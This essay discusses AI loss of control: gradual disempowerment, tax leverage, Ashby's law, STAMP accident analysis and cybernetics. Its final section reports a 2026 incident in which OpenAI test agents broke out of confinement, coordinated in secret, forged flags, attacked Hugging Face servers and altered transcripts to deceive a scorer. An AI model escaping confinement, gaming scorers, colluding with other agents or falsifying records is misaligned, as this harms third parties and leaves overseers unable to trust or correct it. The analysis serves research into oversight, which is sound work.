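*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry about dependence to whole societies. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improves gradually and no machine seizes power.

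The argument assumes that institutions serve people partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. An institution that treated these people badly enough would run short of them. If AI can do most of what they do, firms, states and cultures will all need them less at the same time.

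The effect on culture is the least obvious. In the past, beliefs that stopped people from supporting themselves tended to die out because the groups that held them did badly. If machines grow the food and produce most of the books and films, such beliefs can spread without that check. Tom Davidson, a critic of the paper, calls this a great point in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

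Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people can spend more on lobbying, governments that rely on those companies write laws to suit them, and the media make it seem natural to hand over more decisions. At worst, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Chin and colleagues quote this phrase as close to their own wider idea of losing control.

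*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that dependence doesn't always lead to a loss of control. City dwellers depend completely on farmers for food but can usually outvote them. The paper calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence.

### From wage taxes to political leverage

Taxation is one example of how the mechanism might work. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue, mostly from wages. If a state raised 100 a year, 60 of it from taxes on work, a year-long strike by half the workforce would cost the treasury 30.

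Now suppose firms replace most of their workers with AI. Taxes on work fall to 10, and the government collects 150 from the companies that own the AI systems. With the 40 it still raises from other taxes, it has 200 a year, twice as much as before, and the same strike would cost it only 5. But the AI companies could threaten to move a fifth of their business abroad, which would cost the government 30, so they now have the leverage over the budget that the strikers used to have.

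Public spending changes too. A training scheme that costs 10 and adds 15 to future tax receipts pays for itself, but if most jobs have gone and it adds only 2, the government needs another reason to fund it.

The last step in this account is the weakest, because citizens could still vote out a government that neglects them. For voters to lose that influence, elections would have to depend partly on people's ability to cause trouble if a government ignored the result. Strikes would no longer cause such trouble, and according to the paper, AI-equipped security forces would be able to contain a revolt.

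Oil-funded states offer some evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens (the units of text that AI models process), argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on subsidies and public-sector jobs. But Saudi citizens have little political power, so the country may better illustrate comfortable disempowerment than poverty. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can evidently make a large difference.

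The proposed token tax would replace lost revenue and be introduced before governments lose their incentive to help. But a government funded by token taxes would depend on AI companies instead of workers, so the tax alone would not restore workers' leverage.

### Who would lose power?

Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but doesn't think all humans would lose power as a result. Income that no longer goes to workers would go to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Most people might lose influence, but those who owned the companies or ran the state would keep theirs. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

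If he is right, dependence is one route to dangers that the two sides already recognise, rather than a third kind of danger. The convincing versions of the story either require misaligned machines, which Wiener's framing covers, or end with a few people in charge of everyone else, which the social-shaping framing covers.

Kulveit replied that someone can formally own something without having real power over it. In the thirteenth century, the English king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects the duties in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say in them. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution rather than the person at its head, who would end up approving whatever they produced. He added that property rights and taxes are only as reliable as the state that enforces them.

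Other readers objected to the royal example. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the monarchy did not lose its power quietly. That power also went to Parliament, which is made up of people. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it better supports Davidson's prediction that power would move from some humans to others.

Davidson's other main argument is that well-aligned AI could warn people. Truthful AI advisers would tell the leaders of a few states and companies that they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough leaders to agree on a remedy. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an aligned AI that made them better than people do.

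Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses the word for a system that does roughly what its developer wants and approves of. He agrees that the scenario would not happen if AI carried out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. With the weaker alignment he describes, personal advisers might not protect people much, since companies and governments would have advisers too and could pay for better ones.

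Davidson also worked out how his argument might fail. Customers may prefer an AI that flatters them, and companies may stop selling one whose warnings make them look bad. Governments may choose systems that justify their plans. Two states that want to slow down together may be unable to check each other's AI, because neither will share its code and training data. He found this case against his argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a failure unlikely. People can check much of what an AI tells them, so developers have to make it truthful on those subjects, and that truthfulness may carry over to others.

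### Past automation and organised resistance

Since 1800, machines have taken over most farm work and much factory work, while workers in many countries have gained the vote, unions and pensions. This is evidence against the simple claim that automation disempowers people. The usual reply is that earlier machines created new work that only people could do, so employers and states still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a technology that competes with people in nearly every role at once. The historical record gives no direct evidence for or against that concern.

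Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that in scenarios of losing control through dependence, feedback always makes matters worse, as if people would watch their influence disappear and do nothing. His historical counterexamples are the English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811–1812, the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He admits that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

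The writers could strike effectively because studios needed scripts, and this kind of leverage is what gradual disempowerment would remove. A toy model, which comes from neither paper, makes the disagreement clearer. Let d be the share of their influence that people have lost. Each year competition increases the loss at rate a, and resistance reduces it at a rate b that is scaled down by the influence people have left:

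d(t+1) = d(t) + [a − b(1 − d(t))] · d(t).

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the two forces balance when people have lost half their influence. Resistance reduces a loss of 0.40 to 0.392 the next year, and the loss keeps falling. A loss of 0.60 grows to 0.612 and keeps growing. With the same willingness to resist, people can reverse the loss only while it is below half.

Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later, because a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond. In the model, that is good advice only if people can tell they have not yet passed the threshold. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that they may find out too late.

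### What anyone has measured

The values of a and b above are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated real ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, find the tipping points, and measure which remedies work. It concludes that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

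*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* uses a scale from 0 to 1 as shorthand for human agency, but doesn't specify how influence is divided among people. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone has half their former influence, or that half the population has kept all of theirs and the rest have none. An index that reported only an average would therefore miss much of what Davidson and Kulveit disagree about. Researchers have proposed a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but the work is at an early stage.

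The closest existing research is about individuals. *Who's in Charge* (2026) examines how real conversations with chatbots may disempower their users. It connects this to institutions by hypothesizing that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well. Economically important work would then drift away from those values. Conversation data can't show whether firms or governments have changed in this way.

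Parts of the tax argument are easier to check because statistical offices already publish labour's share of national income and the sources of tax revenue. Researchers could test whether policy follows public opinion less closely as revenue from wages falls, although they would have to separate the effect of AI from other causes of political change. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have traced the whole chain from AI adoption through public revenue to political influence.

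Both Davidson and Kulveit allow for a clear fall in wage taxes, so seeing one would not settle their argument. It would be more useful to record how often ministers or company directors try to overrule an AI system, how long the change takes, and what stops working in the meantime.

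## The case for combining technical and social control

The tenants need a thermostat that responds to its dial and the right to turn that dial. An engineer can fix the thermostat and a lawyer can change the lease, but someone has to notice that the tenants need both changes. People who would combine the technical and social framings want a single way to analyse machines and organisations together. They draw on a new general theory of control, safety engineering, and the cybernetics that followed Wiener.

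### Four conditions for control

The broadest proposal comes from Chin and colleagues. Their definition of control, setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, rules out goals that nature or luck takes care of. Nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen anyway, and a lottery winner was not in control of winning. Apart from that, anyone or anything that can have goals may be in control, including a company or a research community, if four conditions hold:

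1. It can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
2. It has a working control loop.
3. It has requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs its plans.
4. The sub-goals it gives to other people or machines are aligned with its main goal.

A delivery company that wants its parcels to arrive on time must choose another route or date when snow closes a road. It must know where its trucks are and have enough of them. Its drivers' goals must also be compatible with delivery. If the company pays a bonus for each barcode that a driver scans at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the parcel, keep it and collect the bonus. A failed brake and a badly designed bonus both reduce the company's control over deliveries, so the analysis has to cover how the company manages its drivers as well as how it maintains its trucks.

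Chin and colleagues discuss cases at three scales. They usually use each case to illustrate one condition, but all four conditions apply to every case. At the scale of a person, they cite randomised trials in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant. After the researchers withdrew the assistant without warning, these people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant.

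Their organisation is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine ones in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. The company slowed its hiring and let its workforce shrink. Service then got worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire again.

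One of their examples for humanity as a whole is how social media platforms rank posts. In a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 X users, switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made their political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they switched back.

| Condition | Person: learning fractions | Organisation: Klarna | Humanity: ranked feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
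| Setting and changing goals | Mostly intact, though learners gave up on more problems | Intact, since the company reversed its policy | Weak, since no body sets humanity's goals |
| Control loop | Right answers in practice hide what the learner can't do alone | Quick replies were visible at once, poor handling of unusual cases only later | People learn what others think from posts that a company has ranked |
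| Requisite variety | Fewer problems solved without help | Fewer staff for unusual cases | A few ranking systems, so one bias reaches millions |
| Aligned sub-goals | Finishing the exercise works against learning | Cutting costs worked against good service | Holding attention works against what people would endorse on reflection |

Klarna could recover because it could still change its goal and hire people. The humanity column is much less well supported. An experiment on 5,000 users of one platform is weak evidence about eight billion people, and humanity has no meeting where it could set a goal. Chin and colleagues' best example of humanity acting as one is its response to the thinning of the ozone layer. Scientists detected the thinning, governments banned the chemicals responsible, and the layer is gradually recovering. But governments did this by treaty, so the case might equally belong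 under organisations.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar position by studying accidents. Investigators traditionally traced an accident through a chain of events to a broken part or a person's mistake. Analysts using Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP, start from the constraints that should have kept the system safe and look for why nobody enforced them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that STAMP models a system as a hierarchy of control and includes management and regulation in the engineering analysis. An operator controls a machine, managers control the operator, and a regulator controls the company. Orders and rules go down the hierarchy, and reports come back up. Each controller relies on a picture of what is happening below, and an accident can follow when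 that picture is wrong.

An accident of this kind can happen without any part breaking. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software treated the resulting sensor signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software each worked as designed, but the designers had failed to consider how the two would interact.

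A road accident shows how the analysis extends to people. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chin and colleagues mention that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not work out what she was or where she was going. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found failures at the levels above the software.

| Level | What it should have controlled | What went wrong |
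|---|---|---|
| Software | The car's path | It detected Herzberg but misjudged what she was |
| Operator in the car | The car, when the software failed | She was looking at her phone |
| Uber | The operator's attention | It had cut the crew from two to one and rarely checked recordings of operators |
| State of Arizona | Companies testing on its roads | It had no process for approving their safety plans |

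Better software or a second person in the car might have saved Herzberg. An investigator who blamed only the operator would have missed both safeguards, and blaming only the software would have meant missing the second.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applied Leveson's ideas to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published the week before. Roel Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer and works at Delft University of Technology, objects to how the experts define "system" and "safety". They define a system as AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the people who use it, and safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Anyone who uses these definitions will look for remedies in the model and its filters, and may overlook staff training, working procedures or a ban on certain uses.

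His central complaint is that the experts treat safety as reliability. Engineers can test a model for reliability because it is a property of a single part, but safety depends on how the parts, the people and their surroundings interact. A very reliable face-recognition system can do grave harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Airlines fly safely even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because crews get new measurements on the way and train for sudden changes. To take invented figures, if forecasts are wrong 10% of the time and crews catch 99% of the errors, crews rely on a wrong forecast on one flight in a thousand. If forecasts are wrong only 1% of the time but crews never check them, that rises to one flight in a hundred.

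Dobbe also objects to the phrase "unintended harm". A member of the public who relies on a faulty chatbot may not foresee the harm, but developers can once they know how the chatbot fails. If the discussion focuses on what the user intended, responsibility shifts towards the person least able to prevent the accident. His earlier chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), draws on Leveson to argue that operator error is a product of the operator's environment. Uber's lone operator, who had to watch hours of uneventful driving, is a good example.

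Dobbe's boldest conclusion is that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Leveson holds that nobody can call software safe without knowing where people will use it, and the developers of a general-purpose model don't know this. They also work with few physical limits, so when something goes wrong they tend to add another layer of software to a system that nobody fully understands. Dobbe would prefer a simpler model built for the purpose for many safety-critical jobs.

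The argument shows that a developer can't certify a model as safe for every use. It leaves open whether a hospital could use a general-purpose model safely for one defined task, with its own checks, and Dobbe says only that such systems are unsafe "in some ways". His brief doesn't analyse the hazards of any particular AI system. He fairly acknowledges that the experts recommended system safety approaches in the body of their report, though they left them out of the executive summary. Their recommendation helps his case.

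A STAMP analysis still has to consider the model's properties. If an AI agent looks for ways round its monitors, every level above it gets false information about what it is doing. The analyst therefore needs to know how the model behaves under pressure, which is a question for the technical researchers Dobbe criticises.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's older objection is that each added safeguard makes a system more complicated and so creates new ways for it to fail. Leveson's reply, which *Unsafe at any AUC* adopts, is that added controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. A redesign that removes the hazard is best, because it reduces both risk and complexity. The four-stage approval process at Starbucks in South Korea did not meet these conditions. In May 2026 the company advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on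 the anniversary of a massacre of pro-democracy protesters, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly helped to write. Seven people had taken part in the approval. According to press accounts that Chin and colleagues cite, some signed without opening the attachments, and a colleague added the offending slogan later without submitting it for approval.

STAMP has a good record of finding hazards in other complex industries, but *Unsafe at any AUC* lists as an open question whether it will work as well for AI. The method needs a usable account of what each part may do, and engineers can describe a valve or a pilot's checklist far more completely than they can describe a large language model.

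### Ashby's law in numbers

The third condition comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who turned Wiener's ideas into a general theory of regulation in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety sets a limit on how well any regulator can perform with a given number of responses.

Suppose a building needs between 0 and 7 degrees of warming, depending on the day. That makes eight possible disturbances, and they are equally likely. The boiler has four settings, which add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. The best it can do is this:

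| Warming needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler setting | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Degrees short | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two outcomes remain, and no other use of the four settings can reduce them to one. At any one setting, each kind of day gives a different outcome, so each setting can produce a given outcome on only one of the eight kinds of day. Four settings can produce it on at most four, so there must be at least two outcomes across all eight.

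Ashby also put the law in terms of information. Eight equally likely disturbances carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, and a choice between four responses can remove at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When the disturbance alone determines the response,

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit,

and 1 bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely outcomes.

The figure of 3 bits assumes that the eight disturbances are equally likely. If half of all days need no warming and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven disturbances, the uncertainty is about 2.4 bits and the minimum falls to 0.4 bits. The calculation also assumes that the thermostat measures each day's need correctly and that the boiler responds in time. If either assumption fails, the result is worse than the minimum. Four settings are enough if the tenants don't mind being a degree short. The law gives the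 minimum number of outcomes, and people have to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

Having enough responses doesn't help if nobody uses them, so Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Suppose the landlord blocks the highest boiler setting to save fuel. On days that need 6 or 7 degrees, the tenants are now 2 or 3 degrees short. The boiler could have kept them warm, so an engineer who inspected it would find nothing wrong and would have to ask about the landlord's instructions to explain the cold.

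The assumption with the largest consequences for AI is that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. An off switch violates this assumption. If a coding agent is about to make any one of eight mistakes, an engineer who stops it in time leaves the code unchanged in all eight cases, so her single response handles 3 bits of disturbance. A simple switch can therefore be a good safeguard against a much more complicated machine, but only while it is acceptable for nothing to happen. Once a building has no other heating, or a company has no staff who can do the work by hand, switching the machine off is no longer acceptable, and people have to find a response to each of its errors.

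Ashby's full scheme also includes a controller who chooses the outcome that the regulator should aim for. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) concludes from this scheme that control over an outcome requires regulation. Defenders of Wiener's framing make the same argument. But Ashby's law gives no reason to prefer one candidate for controller over another.

### The observer inside the system

Wiener's signalman and Ashby's regulator both monitor something outside themselves. From the late 1960s, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the physicist Heinz von Foerster urged cyberneticians to include themselves in what they studied. This led to second-order cybernetics, which studies systems together with the people who observe them. It survives as a small academic field. Roth and Sales (2025), editors of the journal *Kybernetes*, define its subject as how minds, societies, organisms and technologies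 observe, decide and relate to one another.

In practice, this means asking who chose what to measure and how the measuring changes behaviour. The landlord chose to count touches of the dial as complaints, and the count lost its meaning once the tenants gave up touching the dial. Chin and colleagues illustrate a failure of sensing with a bus company that studies its routes through its own phone app. The company may conclude that few people use a certain bus and withdraw it, when the passengers were elderly people without the app. Improving the app wouldn't correct this, because the company's mistake was to count only app users.

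The same problem affects tests of AI. Meta's safety policy lists a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it among the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control. Evaluators are part of such a model's surroundings, so their results may show only how it behaves when it is being tested.

Second-order cybernetics has produced useful questions of this sort, but few methods that an engineer could apply or a sceptic could test. Its emphasis on the observer also has no natural stopping point, since someone can always ask who is observing the observer, but a safety team has to stop somewhere and act on its best measurements.

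### Does "control" still exclude anything?

A concept that covers broken brakes, bad advertising and changing political opinions may cover too much. Chin and colleagues say that people lose control all the time: "People miss trains. Companies damage goods. Governments lose elections." The last example is awkward for them because voters achieve their goal by stopping the government from achieving its own, and most people would call this democracy working properly.

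The four conditions can also be applied to almost any failure in several ways. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. Chin and colleagues observe that this can be classed as insufficient variety, because the seal couldn't cope with the cold, or as misaligned goals, because the managers put a quick launch ahead of a safe one. Both descriptions are informative. But if investigators can always find some condition that failed, no accident can count against the framework, and nobody can use it to predict which accident to expect.

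On this definition, people could also keep control by lowering their expectations. If a tenant gives up on 20 degrees and aims for 15 instead, she reliably achieves her goal. Chin and colleagues try to prevent this by counting it as a failure when someone replaces a productive goal with a worse one, as judged by that person's higher goals. That works if the tenant still wants to be comfortable. But if she has come to think a cold flat is normal, her higher goals have changed too, and the definition gives no grounds for saying she has lost anything.

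The wide definition is therefore a poor replacement for the narrow one in a law or an incident report, where people need to know whether an operator could have stopped a machine. It is more useful as a list of places to look once something has gone wrong. Chin and colleagues also suggest identifying serious failures by whether they die away or spread. A missed train is a failure that dies away, because the traveller takes the next one, but at a company that has dismissed everyone who understood a process, each failure may make the next one harder to repair. This test places slow disempowerment among the most serious failures, along with the rare and irreversible ones that defenders of Wiener's framing also rank highest.

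### When controllers want different things

Chin and colleagues always ask who is in control, so they can describe conflicts that a single "we" would hide. In their account of democracy, voters keep a government aligned with them by limiting what it can do without losing office. The government can also restrict the voters, for example by limiting free speech. AI that helps a government watch its citizens shifts control from them to the government.

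Requisite variety and alignment also conflict with each other. A company that wants its drivers to follow instructions exactly must take away some of their freedom to respond to events, and they may then cope worse with a closed road. Managers can see a drivers' union as a possible source of misalignment, while drivers see it as a way to get more options. Chin and colleagues present both views, and nothing in their four conditions favours either. They reasonably criticise AI companies that had Kenyan workers label disturbing material for the companies' benefit. But the theory of control implies only that the companies were in control and the workers were not, so the criticism rests on a separate judgement about exploitation.

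System safety faces the same difficulty at an earlier stage. A STAMP analysis starts with a list of losses that the system must prevent, and the rest of the analysis depends on that list. If the Dutch tax office had written the list alone, it might have included only benefits paid to people who weren't entitled to them, and the analysts would have recommended stricter checks. If parents had helped to write it, it would probably have included a family ruined by a false accusation, and the analysts would have looked for ways to stop officials reclaiming all of a family's benefits over a missing document. Dobbe criticises the International AI Safety Report for not explaining how the risks it covers were chosen. He hopes that system safety will give "voice and power" to people who suffer from hazardous technology. The method allows them to take part, but someone with authority has to include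 them.

People can lose control of a system without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025. If one of those services fails, many customers lose control at once. Operators, companies and the public have largely the same interests in such cases, so analysts who consider technical and social control together can recommend spare capacity or a second supplier without first settling whose goals should prevail.

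### Can anyone steer a society?

Wiener might have been the most reluctant supporter of this programme. In *Cybernetics*, he wrote that friends such as Mead and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had urged him to apply his ideas to social problems, and that he couldn't share their hopes. One reason was a shortage of data. The statistics he used for predicting aircraft need long runs of observations under nearly constant conditions, and societies don't stay constant. He thought there was little use in pooling figures on the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process was introduced. A government that changes its economic policy every five years gets only four trials in twenty years, and the economy itself changes over that time.

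His other reason anticipated second-order cybernetics. An astronomer can study a star without affecting it, but Wiener noted that an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the market. He concluded that much of social science would have to keep using the narrative methods of historians.

Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec (2025) go further and deny that anyone controls a social system. Their argument, as Chin and colleagues report it, builds on autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced to define living things and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann extended to society. On this view, a political system or a market responds to outside events only in its own terms, so outsiders can disturb it but can't instruct it. *The Communication of Meaning and the Structuration of Expectations* (2009) draws on the same tradition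 to argue that codes of communication select what counts in a society, at a level largely beyond the control of individuals. For example, if a parliament taxes AI to discourage its use, firms will treat the tax as a cost to minimise, and some will move their computers abroad.

Watson and Brezovec recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways it can absorb. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control. For example, a company can get parcels delivered by setting pay and deadlines and leaving the driving decisions to its drivers. Kimmel (2023), in *Inviting systemic self-organization*, takes a middle position, in which people regulate complex systems by "riding on" their dynamics rather than working against them.

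Much of this disagreement is about the word "control". The rest can be settled case by case, by checking whether an intervention reliably leads to the result people intended. The recovery of the ozone layer is evidence against the view that such control is never possible, but it was a favourable case, because a small number of firms made the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Few attempts to steer AI will have both advantages.

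The record of applying cybernetics to society is discouraging. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever* (2019), credits cybernetics with rockets, robots and automated assembly lines, but calls its broader applications "an almost unequivocal failure" that produced little of use for social organisation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in his online notebook on cybernetics that the subject had dissolved into other sciences. He thought that control in animals, machines and societies works by different mechanisms, with few similarities beyond generalities such as the need for feedback.

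In 2021, Shalizi added that this had been "a little harsh". He had assumed that everyone who needed the idea of an effective feedback channel already had it, which he now considered too optimistic. His correction supports a modest version of combining technical and social control. The Dutch tax office received years of complaints and did not act on them. Someone could have found the fault without advanced theory by asking whether the complaints could change a decision.

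### Project Cybersyn

The most ambitious test took place in Chile. By 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising factories faster than it could find people to run them, and it invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help. Beer's team began to connect the factories to Santiago by telex, a network of typewriters that exchanged messages over wires, and wrote software to pick out unusual figures for output, supplies or absence from work. Beer tried to protect the factories' freedom to manage themselves by sending each warning first to the factory concerned. It moved up a level only if the factory had not solved the problem within a set time. In terms of Ashby's law, he wanted most disturbances handled close to where they arose, because a ministry could never have enough responses for all of them.

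When truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where supplies were short, and moved goods with the trucks they still had. The government survived the strike, and the network probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. The rest of the system lagged behind. Data often arrived too late to be useful, and the futuristic control room that made the project famous remained a prototype. A military coup ended the project in September 1973.

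In *Control*, the political economist Milton Mueller counts Cybersyn among the practical failures of social cybernetics. He quotes the historian Eden Medina's conclusion that real-time processing of data from most of the economy "remained a pipe dream". This is a fair verdict on the technical promise, but Cybersyn is a less conclusive test of whether such a system could ever work, because it had under two years, little computing power and powerful enemies.

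Mueller's deeper objection would apply even with better computers. An organisation, like a designed machine, is supposed to have a well-specified objective, but a society consists of many people and organisations with different purposes. The truck owners wanted a different government. A faster telex network could help officials get round the strike, but it could not make the truck owners share the officials' aims. The evidence for a combined approach is therefore better at the scale of Uber or Klarna, where investigators can name the controllers and check what each one knew, than at the scale of a country.

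Beer also planned a way for citizens to respond to the government. Under a scheme called Cyberfolk, each home would have a dial that people could turn towards "happy" or "unhappy" during a politician's broadcast. The readings would have given the government a sense of public feeling, but Mueller points out that the plan left open how they would become laws or policies, and how far they would bind officials.

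## What the incidents of 2026 say about machines and the organisations running them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI itself had trouble turning feedback into decisions. Its staff received several warnings that AI agents under test were breaking out of their confinement, but the tests continued. In this and other cases from that year, we can separate what the machine did beyond its instructions from what the organisation got wrong, and see how late the correction came and whom the delay harmed.

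### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a piece of hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in an environment without direct internet access, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them.

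Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone then found a way to leave one another messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that the attackers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

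The trouble started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI's own tests used 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

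Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing the task. They didn't submit it because their instructions said that other approaches would fail, and they had read in the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag on the first evening. Instead, the group spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that it attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

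### Clear instructions and a different lesson from training

The instructions already stated the purpose clearly, as Wiener usually advised. They told each agent to use only the specified flaw. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

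OpenAI found a likely explanation when it went back through its training records. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, the agent had to put a particular time stamp on a post, but its tools could not set one. It took control of parts of the computer it should not have touched, set the time stamp, and was also rewarded. OpenAI reports that both cheating and this kind of probing became more common in training runs that contributed to the research model.

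The agents therefore had two specifications, the written instructions and the rewards, which conflicted on impossible tasks. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded the agents for ignoring limits, then told them to respect the limits. This is still Wiener's problem of the badly chosen purpose, but the fault was in the training, so rewording the task would not have removed it. Samuel could fairly say that the behaviour came only from what OpenAI had put in, but OpenAI didn't know it had done so until it searched millions of records afterwards.

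Some of the behaviour fits Wiener's account less well. A machine that literally pursues its own score shouldn't sacrifice it, yet some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, to get results that would help other agents. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. OpenAI thinks the models worked together unasked because they had been trained to work in teams with an official tool. This is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

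The agents showed no sign of the will to dominate that Pinker thinks people wrongly expect of intelligent machines. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Pinker's confidence in testing is harder to defend, because the harm here came from a test.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the alterations they found were small trials, and the stated aim was always to deceive the automated scorer, never people. The two reports don't quite agree on whether such attempts changed the record, and anyone who relies on that record for feedback needs to know which is right. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues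 say agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's own chronology shows how many chances it had to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
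| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of a shared software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
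| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Twenty-three days passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery of 20 July. Wiener's overseer reacts too late and lacks information, but some of OpenAI's staff had the information in time, having already linked the activity to a message board and a particular test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes the report as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

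The agents could still be shut down. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process killed them. Activity on the board fell sharply, well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. An apparently unrelated shutdown did much of what OpenAI's staff could have done deliberately two weeks earlier.

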